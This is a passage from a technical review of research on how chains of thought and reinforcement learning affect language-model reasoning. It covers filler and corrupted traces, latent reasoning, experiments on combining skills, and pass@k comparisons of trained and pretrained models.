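Most models have had no practice using filler. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) gave models that practice by training them on irrelevant text from the start. The models had to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. In the normal training data, each maze came with a list of the cells a standard route-finding algorithm considered, followed by the correct route. In a second version, the researchers shuffled these lists among the mazes, so that each maze came with the list for a different one.

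On mazes of the kind used in training, models trained on the wrong records found a valid route 83 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for models trained on the right records and 10 percent for models trained on routes alone. In a second pair of models, trained on cave-like mazes, the one trained on the wrong records scored 95 percent on an unfamiliar type of cave, and the one trained on the right records scored 62 percent. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy for both kinds of model, but those trained on the wrong records still never wrote a valid record of the maze they were given.

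Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency in the training text matters more than its meaning. In an experiment with fewer mazes, replacing a small share of the records lowered accuracy, but replacing most or all of them raised it again. This is evidence against the idea that intermediate text always helps models because it describes a correct procedure.

A later study from an overlapping group limits how far the result extends. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial word problems that need a known number of arithmetic steps, up to 15 in training and up to 23 in testing. Within the training range, irrelevant chains did not improve accuracy. Models trained on chains from other problems answered 82 percent of problems correctly, compared with 88 percent for models trained with no chain. The 82 percent resembles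 the maze result, but the high average came from short problems.

| Chains in training | Mazes of the training kind | 15-step problems | 20-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 99% | 83% |
| From another problem | 83% | 20% | 17% |
| None | 10% | 25% | 18% |

Without a relevant chain, the models' arithmetic scores at 20 steps were close to what always answering zero would get, which is about 15 percent. The results may differ between the tasks because a network can do much of the route-finding in parallel, while long calculations depend more on earlier results. Neither study tests this explanation. The maze experiment shows that irrelevant text can help on some tasks, but in the arithmetic experiment relevant content became essential as the number of steps grew.

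A chain can help without being a valid derivation, though. Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the words in the first part of each training chain, keeping the names and values, and left the later steps intact. With about 30 percent of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 75 percent of 15-step problems, three times the score without a chain, even though none of its chains passed the checker. The model trained only on correct chains also began to write flawed ones on harder problems. At 23 steps, 32 percent of its correct answers came with an invalid chain, usually because a step used the wrong quantity.

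*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) varies the damage more finely across 361 training set-ups. Some pair a wrong chain with a right answer, others do the reverse, and the errors come early or late. As the title indicates, later reinforcement learning can repair such damage, so the chains a model first trains on don't permanently determine how it reasons.

### Chains that a model barely uses

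Reinforcement learning can also produce reasoning chains that have little effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a model with 3 billion weights on 40 different tasks. They then cut off its chains at every point and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If that probability barely changes after the first few words, the rest of the chain can't be contributing much to the answer.

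The chain's influence fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and by the end it was close to zero on 18. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. This worked about as well or better on the tasks where the model's chains had mattered least and were least informative to a reader. The chain's influence rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Brief training on good written chains beforehand also helped.

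Therefore, when a model that writes chains of reasoning improves, writing them is not always the cause. A small model could solve these tasks by answering directly, so the finding is probably weaker evidence about problems that need many dependent steps.

### Invented symbols and internal vectors

If a chain of thought works by recording results, the record shouldn't have to be in English. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, tested this by adding 64 new symbols to the vocabulary of existing models. Before each answer, the model writes a sequence of up to 128 of these symbols instead of ordinary reasoning.

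The symbols mean nothing at first, so the researchers trained the model on sequences containing a question, a written chain of reasoning, a string of symbols and the answer. They prevented the model from attending to the written chain when it produced the answer, so information in the chain could affect the answer only through the symbols. They then removed the written chains and trained the model to produce symbols from the question alone, before finishing with reinforcement learning. The table gives the results on MATH-500 for a model with 8 billion weights.

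| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Identical pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Invented symbols | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written chains, with the same kinds of training | 92.6% | 1,671 |

The symbols, which no person can read, nearly matched written reasoning with less than a tenth of the tokens, while the same amount of meaningless filler made the model worse. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the symbols before the model answered, accuracy fell by about 8 points, back to roughly the level of the original model.

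Language still helped create the code. When the researchers skipped the stage with written chains and used only reinforcement learning, the model scored 82.0 percent, no better than before. It is also unclear whether the symbols replaced written reasoning on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, the symbol-writing model scored within about a point of the one with written chains, but it produced an average of 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of those could be symbols, so nearly all of them must have been ordinary text, which may have included reasoning.

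Other models drop tokens and feed internal vectors back into the network. A vector can hold much more than a token and, like a token, returns to the first layer, so in principle it allows the same long sequence of steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) examined a small model that uses six such vectors. Its task was to take a number, multiply it by the next number in a list, add 1, keep the remainder after dividing by 50, and repeat.

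On problems with two or three steps, Liang and Pan could read the correct intermediate values from the vectors, and changing the early vectors changed the answer. From four steps on, they could reliably find only the last one or two values. The model could often get the answer without the earlier ones, because some multiplications give the same remainder for different numbers. Multiplying by 10, for instance, leaves only five possible remainders. When the researchers divided by a prime number instead, only multiplying by zero had this effect. Accuracy dropped, and the intermediate values became faint or disappeared.

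Internal vectors can therefore hold a recorded state, but this three-layer model didn't learn to maintain one through a long calculation. A larger or better-trained model might learn to do so.

### Serial steps with a recorded state

Padding and pause tokens recover little of the benefit of reasoning, and using more words for the same plan rarely helps. These results don't fit the simplest extra-computation view, in which any added text helps because it adds passes. They still fit a version in which a chain helps by allowing more steps in sequence, each able to use what earlier ones recorded. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly describes reasoning tokens as the stored state of a process that continues across separate passes, whatever the tokens mean when read as English.

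This version also has to account for filler, since the transplants show that capable networks can do useful work at positions with meaningless text, and on some tasks the gain is large. But the number of layers in the network still limits how many steps of that work can happen in sequence.

Chollet's account needs a smaller correction. The programs he describes don't have to be in natural language, and the visible text may not reliably describe what the network is doing. His central idea, that a chain can hold instructions and results for later use, is compatible with all the evidence here, as is the surviving extra-computation view. The two now differ mainly on whether the procedure in the chain is a new combination or a practised one. Deleting or replacing text can't settle that, because the model has to keep track of results in either case.

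## Experiments that train models to combine skills

Researchers need to know exactly what a model was trained on to tell whether a combination of skills is new to it. Nobody outside the companies knows this for commercial models, so researchers teach artificial skills to small models and control which combinations appear in training. If a model then solves a combination it never saw, it must have combined the skills while working on the test problem, rather than retrieving a combination stored during training. Chollet's argument requires the model to do this.

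### Nested string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that each change a string of letters, with meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights what each function does on its own. To do this, they had the model solve problems with the function's definition in the prompt, then trained it on its correct solutions with the definitions deleted, so it had to remember what each name meant.

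One of the test problems applies three functions to the string "htoek":

func_10(func_14(func_2("htoek")))

The innermost function, func_2, removes the vowels and leaves "htk". Next, func_14 doubles each letter to give "hhttkk". Finally, func_10 alternates lower and upper case, so the answer is "hHtTkK". The prompt gives the functions' names but not their definitions, so the model has to recall all three and apply them from the inside out.

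In a second stage of training, copies of the model practised on single functions or on pairs. Some learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer. Another learned by imitation, training on its own correct solutions over several rounds. This stage used only some of the functions, and the table gives accuracy on combinations of the others.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
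|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitation on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning that included problems with two nested functions, but none with more, raised the model's accuracy on problems with four from about 1 percent to about 15 percent.

The first row is surprising because that model got about 90 percent of single-function problems right. If it had applied three functions in order with the same reliability, it would have solved about 73 percent of the three-function problems. That estimate is probably somewhat high, since later functions often work on longer strings. The model's main error was failing to combine the functions. More than half of the time it ignored the nesting, for instance by applying one function and stopping. After reinforcement learning on pairs,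 this error disappeared, and most of the remaining mistakes came from misapplying a single function.

The model can't have stored the test combinations, because the second stage never used those functions. It learned a general routine in training and assembled each new combination in its chain of thought. In its printed solution to the "htoek" problem, it first doubles the letters of the original string, then goes back, removes the vowels, and doubles the remaining letters. This supports Chollet's view of recombination. As Lambert proposed, though, the model did it in one stream of text, without a separate evaluator.

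On hard problems with five nested functions, the lead of the model trained with reinforcement learning over the model from the first stage grew from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as the number of samples rose, so reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more reliable on those problems.

The routine may not be new. Llama had almost certainly been trained on code containing many nested function calls. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 solutions that each used a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. If so, the second stage partly restored an ability that the first had suppressed.

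### Number puzzles, where the model has to choose the steps

The string problems specify which functions to use and in what order, but in Countdown, a number puzzle, the model has to choose the operations and their order itself. Given 95, 14 and 18 and a target of 99, for example, it has to find an expression such as 95 + 18 − 14.

Yuan and colleagues taught some models basic Countdown skills by imitation, but never trained them on Countdown with reinforcement learning. On three-number puzzles, a model with these skills scored about 17 percent. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 percent, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35 percent. A model that had practised combining string functions but had no Countdown skills failed completely. Practice at combining one kind of skill can therefore help a model combine another kind, provided it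 already has the basic skills the new task requires. The benefit was much smaller on four-number puzzles, where the best model scored about 6 percent.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and examined the structure of their solutions. In (8 − 2) × (5 + 4), the two halves are separate subtasks, while in 8 − (2 × (5 + 4)), each outer operation needs the result of the one inside it. After reinforcement learning, the models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and some of their solutions had structures that were absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced structures first and stayed weak on structures like the second example, which nest operations on the right.

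These results are closer to what Chollet described, because the model has to choose a procedure as well as carry it out. But arithmetic has only four basic operations, and a model can check an expression by calculating it, so Countdown is much easier to search than an ARC puzzle.

### Combinations that training stores

Reinforcement learning can also build combined steps into the weights. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* studies a model that rewrites strings of symbols by applying simple rules. During reinforcement learning, the model began to merge several rule applications into one step. Some merged steps replaced a chain of rules it would otherwise have applied in order, and others applied independent rules at once. The model kept reusing these merged steps.

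In this case the model forms the new combination during training. When it later uses a merged step on a test problem, it retrieves something it has practised, although it may still join several merged steps in a new way. This resembles the search during training that Lambert described, and it gives the model more programs to use later.

The same study helps explain why imitation did so badly on the string functions. Imitation training led the model to take many shortcuts, often invalid ones, while reinforcement learning led it to concentrate on valid steps it could reuse. Imitation in the string experiment used only correct solutions, so it would discard any attempt that stopped after one function. Reinforcement learning also made wrong solutions less likely, so it would directly correct a model that often stopped early.

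### Joining remembered facts with facts in the prompt

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied when reinforcement learning creates new combinations of skills and when it only makes existing ones more likely. They used two skills, recalling facts from training and finding facts in the prompt. In one question, the model must give the occupation of a new chief editor's business partner. The prompt names the editor, but the model must recall from training who the business partner is.

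The researchers invented biographies with 39 kinds of relation, such as spouse or mentor, and trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Each answer in the imitation data listed the linking facts in order. The tests used three kinds of combined question. The first kind reused a sequence of relations from the combined training questions, but with different people. The second put familiar relations in a new sequence. The third and hardest kind included a relation that no training question had used.

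| Training | Familiar sequence | New sequence | New relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on the separate skills | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Imitation on combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |
| Imitation on the separate skills, then reinforcement learning on combined questions | 73% | 61% | 51% |
| Imitation on separate and combined questions together | 80% | 63% | 43% |

A model trained by imitation on about 181,000 combined questions did well on familiar sequences but poorly on new relations. Teaching a model the separate skills first, then using reinforcement learning on only 12,800 combined questions, nearly tripled the score on new relations.

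Much of the benefit seems to come from learning the separate skills well, with reinforcement learning adding a smaller amount. In the last row of the table, imitation on a mixture of all the material did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the first two tests and came within 8 points of it on the third. This weakens Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning is essential for this kind of generalization.

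The effect of reinforcement learning also depended on whether the model had first learned the separate skills. If it had, it still outperformed its version from before reinforcement learning even with 512 samples per question. If imitation had used only combined questions, the earlier version had almost caught up by 32 samples. Reinforcement learning created apparently new solutions in the first case and mainly made existing ones more likely in the second. It helped much less if the model had learned only one of the two skills.

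Questions about either skill alone required two to five linked facts, so the model could already follow a chain of relations before it saw any combined question. It still had to learn to switch between memory and the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, 86 percent of the errors examined occurred on facts in the prompt. Afterwards, 70 percent occurred on remembered facts, usually near the end of the chain, which suggests that the model had largely learned to switch.

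No training question had used the new relations, so the model assembled the sequences containing them at test time. As in the string problems, though, the question's wording specified the steps.

### More reliable single steps

A model that can already carry out a sequence of operations but makes too many mistakes might not need to learn a routine for combining skills. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* by training models with reinforcement learning on single operations only, then giving them problems with two to five operations in a row.

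One of the four artificial systems uses triples of letters, where A stands for 0, B for 1 and so on up to Z for 25. To combine two triples, the model adds the values in each position, starting again at A after Z. Combining A, C, Z with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The other three systems involve coded distances, knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's Cube. The training set contained only single operations, 12,800 in total.

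The explanation relies on the fact that step probabilities multiply, as described earlier. Raising the reliability of each step from 30 to 70 percent raises the success rate on a five-step problem from about 0.24 to 17 percent. At the lower rate, a model would fail all of 128 attempts about 73 percent of the time, so it could look unable to solve the problem even though it can do every step.

Wang and colleagues selected the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. After training, the models solved 22.6 percent of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the ones they solved was about 60 percent. Accuracy on whole problems also correlated with the product of the accuracies on the separate steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96.

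If a model fails a problem 128 times, that is only weak evidence that it can't solve it, because its true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent. For some of the apparently new abilities, training may therefore have made rare successes common. Even so, a rise from at most about 2.3 percent to an average of 60 percent is large enough to matter in practice.

Because training included no combinations, the models must have combined the operations at test time. This was simple, however, because the expression gave the order and each step applied the same kind of operation to the previous result. The experiment therefore fits the extra-computation view well. Reinforcement learning made familiar steps more reliable, and running the network for longer let the models carry them out in sequence. The experiment also shows that making individual steps more reliable can greatly extend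 what a model can solve.

The training rewarded average performance across all the tasks, and it made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some operations they had previously done well. The Qwen models declined much less.

### When practising the parts is not enough

In the string experiment, by contrast, training on single functions left accuracy near zero on problems that combined three functions. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning on the separate skills alone helped little on combined questions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem more systematically. It represented each task as a graph whose points are uses of a skill and whose arrows show which results each use needs.

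Their tasks come from basic programming and involve data structures such as lists and trees. Starting with the list [1, 2, 3] and counting positions from 0, a model might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and then insert 5 at position 1. The list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], and finally [2, 5, 4, 3].

The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights for the same number of steps, some on single operations and others on whole sequences. Training used problems of size 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30. They compared three kinds of graph:

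- **One skill repeated.** Practice on single insertions improved accuracy on sequences of insertions only slightly. Practice on sequences improved both.
- **Different skills in sequence.** When problems mixed insertions and deletions, practice on single operations gave little or no improvement on sequences. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, showed the same pattern.
- **Branches that meet again.** Here the model had to summarize parts of a list separately and then combine the summaries. All the copies were nearly perfect at the single operations, but those trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the whole task as the lists grew. Training on whole tasks did much better, though accuracy still dropped steeply.

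He and colleagues explain the difference with an upper limit on failure. Let ε be the average error rate on single operations and T the number of steps in a sequence. Then

chance of failing the sequence ≤ C · ε

where C measures how well single-operation practice covers the situations that arise within a sequence. C is at least T, and it equals T only if practice includes those situations in the same proportions. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1 percent, matched practice would keep the failure rate at or below 20 percent. If some situation is ten times as common in sequences as in practice, C is at least 200 and the formula guarantees nothing.

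Average accuracy can therefore hide a serious weakness. A model that practised 20 operations equally often might get 19 of them right every time and average 95 percent, but fail every sequence that contained the twentieth. Branching tasks also sometimes require the model to choose which of several operations to do next, and single-operation practice never includes that choice.

This partly reconciles the results. Wang and colleagues' problems repeat one kind of operation in familiar notation, so unreliable steps were probably the main obstacle. Yuan and colleagues' model did well on single functions but ignored the nesting, and more practice on single functions didn't correct this. In the experiments by He and colleagues, single-operation practice helped at least a little when the skill stayed the same, but hardly at all once skills alternated.

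The combinations a model practices on also have to be easy enough. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems in which each part used the previous answer. When imitation training included some two-part examples, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts produced large gains. Without those examples it produced none, even though the model could solve each kind of part separately. The study presents this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, but they started reinforcement learning with pairs, some of which the model could already solve. A model that starts with longer chains may never earn a reward, which would leave it nothing to learn from.

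### Combining without written working

All the successful models so far could write out intermediate steps. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) used tasks in which the model outputs only the final translation. In one task, the command "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN, and the test commands require longer outputs than the training commands do.

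With one sample, a Llama model trained by imitation got 11 percent of these long commands right, and further reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward raised this to 19 percent. With ten samples, both versions reached 24 percent. On the easier task of turning questions into database queries, reinforcement learning improved the score by about 4 points with one sample and by almost nothing with ten.

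This matches what sharpening predicts, which is that the model already produced the right combination occasionally and training made it more common. Ten samples are too few to rule out differences at larger sample counts, but these results don't show the widening gap that Yuan and colleagues found on deeply nested functions. One possible reason is that these models had nowhere to record intermediate results. The tasks also differ in other ways, so testing this explanation would require training the same model on the same task with and without written reasoning.

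### From invented skills to ordinary mathematics

In these experiments, a model had to learn the parts before it could combine them. The string-trained model without Countdown skills failed at Countdown, and Cheng and colleagues' models needed both ways of finding facts. Models trained by He and colleagues improved only modestly on tasks that required skills missing from their training. In the symbol-rewriting study, seeing the individual rules wasn't enough. Pretraining also had to organize them into procedures that reinforcement learning could later compress. These results agree with Chollet's view that pretraining supplies the pieces, and with Sanfilippo's view that reasoning depends on what pretraining has created.

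Two studies test this on less artificial mathematics, and their results match the pattern in He and colleagues' experiments. *OMEGA* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69 percent on each skill but almost always failed to generalize to problems that required combining two. *Composition-RL* (2026) trains models on pairs of joined problems, where the answer to the first becomes part of the second, and tests them on sets of three joined problems.

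| Model size | Training on ordinary problems | Training on joined pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Models trained on pairs of real mathematics problems could thus solve joined triples at test time. The joined problems still state how one answer feeds into the next. *OMEGA* instead requires a single solution to draw on both skills, which is probably one reason its problems are harder.

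The same limit applies to most of the artificial tasks. Nested functions, lists of operations and questions about relations all specify which parts to combine, and usually in what order. They test whether a model can carry out a new combination much more than whether it can find one. Only Countdown requires much choice, but it has few possible operations and its answers are easy to check. The controlled experiments also use small models (at most 12 billion weights) and skills with clear boundaries. On an unfamiliar problem, a model may have thousands of partly relevant skills and no indication of which ones matter.

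## Comparisons of trained models with the pretrained models they came from

For ordinary mathematics and programming, researchers can't control which combinations a model has practised. They can instead compare a model improved by reinforcement learning with the pretrained model it came from, giving both many attempts at the same problems. If reinforcement learning produced new solutions, the pretrained model shouldn't catch up as the number of attempts grows.

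### Curves that cross

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known version of this test. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions that other groups had already trained with checkable rewards. The pretrained models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, a mathematical version of the smallest one, and Llama 3.1 8B. The six test sets ranged from GSM8K, which has school word problems, to AIME 2024. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem on most sets and 1,024 on AIME.

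The trained models solved more problems when each model had one sample per problem, but the pretrained models matched and then exceeded them as the number of samples rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the largest pretrained model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at 128 samples. Tests on programming and on mathematics with diagrams showed the same pattern, although most of those comparisons started from models that already had some training beyond pretraining.

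The solved problems also overlapped heavily. The pretrained 7-billion-weight model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which its starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight model themselves on 2,000 problems from the olympiad-level Omni-MATH set. The table shows its scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

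| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 sample | Omni-MATH, 256 samples | MATH-500, 1 sample | MATH-500, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, the single-sample score on Omni-MATH had more than doubled, but coverage at 256 samples had hardly changed. Coverage fell clearly only with longer training, by about 5 points, or 43 problems. The six training algorithms Yue and colleagues tried all ended within about 2 points of the pretrained model at 256 samples. On MATH-500, all six scored slightly higher than the pretrained model. These results are good evidence that training added few new solutions, but they don't show that training always removes old ones.

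Yue and colleagues also argued that the pretrained model could have written the trained model's reasoning chains. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability, on average, to the tokens of a text. Under the pretrained model, the trained model's chains had about the same perplexity as the pretrained model's own lowest-perplexity chains.

That test used only two problems, and perplexity is an average, so it can be low even for a chain that the pretrained model would almost never produce. For example, if the pretrained model gives each token in a 1,000-token chain a probability of 90 percent, the chain's perplexity is 1.11. If ten of those tokens are crucial choices with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each, the perplexity rises only to 1.19, but the model would make all ten choices only about once in 10^30 attempts.

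### Lucky guesses, leaked answers and large budgets

A high pass@k on AIME could partly reflect luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would hit the right one about 64 percent of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the chains of reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. On GSM8K, the pretrained model answered 25 problems correctly in less than 5 percent of its attempts at each, and 24 of them had at least one sound chain. For the trained model, it was 23 of 25. On AIME, after removing problems that the model could guess without reasoning, they found sound chains for 5 of 6 problems with the pretrained model and 4 of 6 with the trained one. The pass@k curves also crossed on coding problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

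Errors in reasoning chains are easy to miss when checking by hand. One chain that Yue and colleagues print as correct answers a question about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The pretrained model first gets a negative number of people, writes that this is impossible, and starts again twice before reaching the correct answer, 73. But in the final calculation it uses a total of 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel. The chain shows that a pretrained model can identify a mistake and start again before any reinforcement learning, but it is poor evidence of a sound solution.

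Another worry is that Qwen2.5's pretraining text could have included the 2024 AIME problems and their solutions, since the model came out after the competition. A model that has partly memorized an answer might produce it once in several hundred samples. Later competitions avoid this problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on AIME 2025, which took place after the release of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. With 256 samples, Qwen2.5 7B solved 26.7 percent of the problems both before and after ordinary reinforcement learning, and a Llama model's score fell from 20 to 10 percent. These figures are rough because the test has only 30 problems, but leaked answers can't explain why training didn't help on it.

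The objection to large sampling budgets is the easiest to accept, since few users would pay for 256 answers to one question. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a pretrained model with its trained version on AIME problems. The pretrained model needed about four samples to match one from the trained version, and it didn't fully catch up until 256. For practical purposes, the trained model is much better. But Yue and colleagues were asking what the pretrained model could already do, and a small budget would understate that.

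### Why rare solutions disappear

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that training reduces coverage mainly on borderline problems, which the pretrained model solves roughly 0.2 to 10 percent of the time.

Suppose the pretrained model solves a problem 1 percent of the time. It will then succeed at least once in 256 samples about 92 percent of the time, so the problem usually counts as covered. But reinforcement learning often draws only eight chains per problem, and about 92 percent of these groups contain no right answer and therefore provide no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same weights and make the model's answers more uniform, so the rare correct approach can disappear before training has rewarded it often enough to keep it.

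The same narrowing does no harm on easy problems, where the model's usual answer is already right, and little harm on problems it almost never solves.

Several results from Yue and colleagues fit this account. After training, more problems had success rates near 100 percent or at zero, and fewer had rates of 10 or 20 percent. Drawing 32 chains per problem in training instead of eight improved coverage slightly, as expected if larger groups catch more rare successes. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the pretrained model's didn't restore the lost coverage; added randomness can't easily bring back an approach whose probability has dropped almost to zero.

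Zhou also tested a remedy. If eight samples from the pretrained model contain no right answer to a problem, training ignores the reward on that problem and instead penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Zhou reports that this raised coverage above the pretrained model's. However, the paper's counts are inconsistent, because it lists 654 borderline problems lost in training but only 201 problems lost overall. The arithmetic and Yue and colleagues' results support the explanation better than these measurements do.

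If the explanation is right, the downward part of the crossing is largely a side effect of how current training samples problems, so it is weak evidence about whether reinforcement learning could produce new combinations of knowledge under better conditions.

### Training that widens coverage

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models hadn't trained for long enough. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves. But coverage fell steadily in Yue and colleagues' own longer run, so length alone can't explain the improvement, and the controls must matter too.

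Cai and colleagues' own method addresses problems that give no reward. They draw 256 samples per training problem to find those the model rarely or never solves. A stronger teacher model then writes worked solutions to 20 to 43 of these problems, and the researchers train the model on these solutions before running reinforcement learning on a suitably hard range of problems. They repeat the cycle three times. Averaged over five starting models and three tests, the method raised coverage at 256 samples by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The table shows some of the scores at 256 samples.

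| Model and test | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 12.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MATH-500 | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |

The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, and Cai and colleagues didn't test a version with those solutions but no reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the result. A few dozen solutions are too few to teach a model many new methods, but they can change how it approaches problems in general.

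Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen3 8B solved 23 percent of AIME 2024 and 12 percent of AIME 2025 with 256 samples, but Zhang and colleagues measured 68 percent for the pretrained Qwen3 model of that size on four years of AIME problems, including these two. A model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning chains scored zero on AIME 2024 with one sample. An unsuitable prompt or a tight length limit could cause such low scores. If so, some of the improvement might come from learning to finish an answer under those conditions.

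In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with ordinary reinforcement learning, using no teacher. Evolution strategies make many copies of a model, add small random changes to each copy's weights, and score the copies on the training problems. The algorithm then shifts the original weights towards the changes that scored well. Ba and colleagues used 32 random changes per update and gave both methods the same amount of computation.

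They expected variety among the copies to help. If one copy solves a problem 50 percent of the time and another solves it 10 percent of the time, then drawing one sample from each gives at least one correct answer 55 percent of the time. Drawing two samples from a single model with the average success rate of 30 percent does so only 51 percent of the time. The final model is a single set of weights, so the update may not preserve this advantage, but Ba and colleagues prove that it can under certain conditions.

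In the easier set-up, three models were trained on GSM8K. Ordinary reinforcement learning left coverage below the starting model's at both 16 and 32 samples in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised the average score at 1, 16 and 32 samples, though reinforcement learning gained more at one sample. Whether training on right and wrong answers reduces coverage therefore depends on the algorithm. But 32 samples are too few to show that the starting model couldn't have found the extra solutions.

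The same applies, less strongly, to Cai and colleagues' results, since 256 failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.2 percent. Their curriculum probably made some very rare solutions common and may have added new ones. The string-function experiment described earlier is still the clearest evidence of a gap that widens with more samples.

### Searching with the model's own probabilities

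If the pretrained model already has the ability, it should be possible to bring it out without changing any weights. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by drawing answers from a sharpened version of the model's distribution. They raised the probability of each complete answer to a power α, usually 4, and rescaled, so likely answers became much more likely.

Sharpening whole answers differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. In the earlier example of a model that starts with "A" or "B", a temperature of 1/4 raises the chance of starting with "A" from 60 to 84 percent. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power instead gives the one common "B" answer a probability of about 93 percent, because the probability of starting with "A" is split among four less likely answers. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours first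 steps after which the probability is concentrated on few answers.

Nobody can calculate the sharpened distribution directly, since that would mean adding up every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with a search. The model writes 192 tokens. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions. It keeps the new one with probability

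min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)])

where p is the pretrained model's probability for a text and q(new | old) is the probability that a rewrite of the old text produces the new one. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another 192 tokens and the process repeats. On MATH-500 this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The table compares the method with reinforcement learning on MATH problems for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is a programming test, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions.

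| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, the search came within 4 points of reinforcement learning without further training or an outside checker. It also kept the pretrained model's variety, matching its coverage at large sample sizes. But lowering the temperature alone provided 19 of the 25 points the search gained, so much of reinforcement learning's apparent gain on this test comes from less random sampling.

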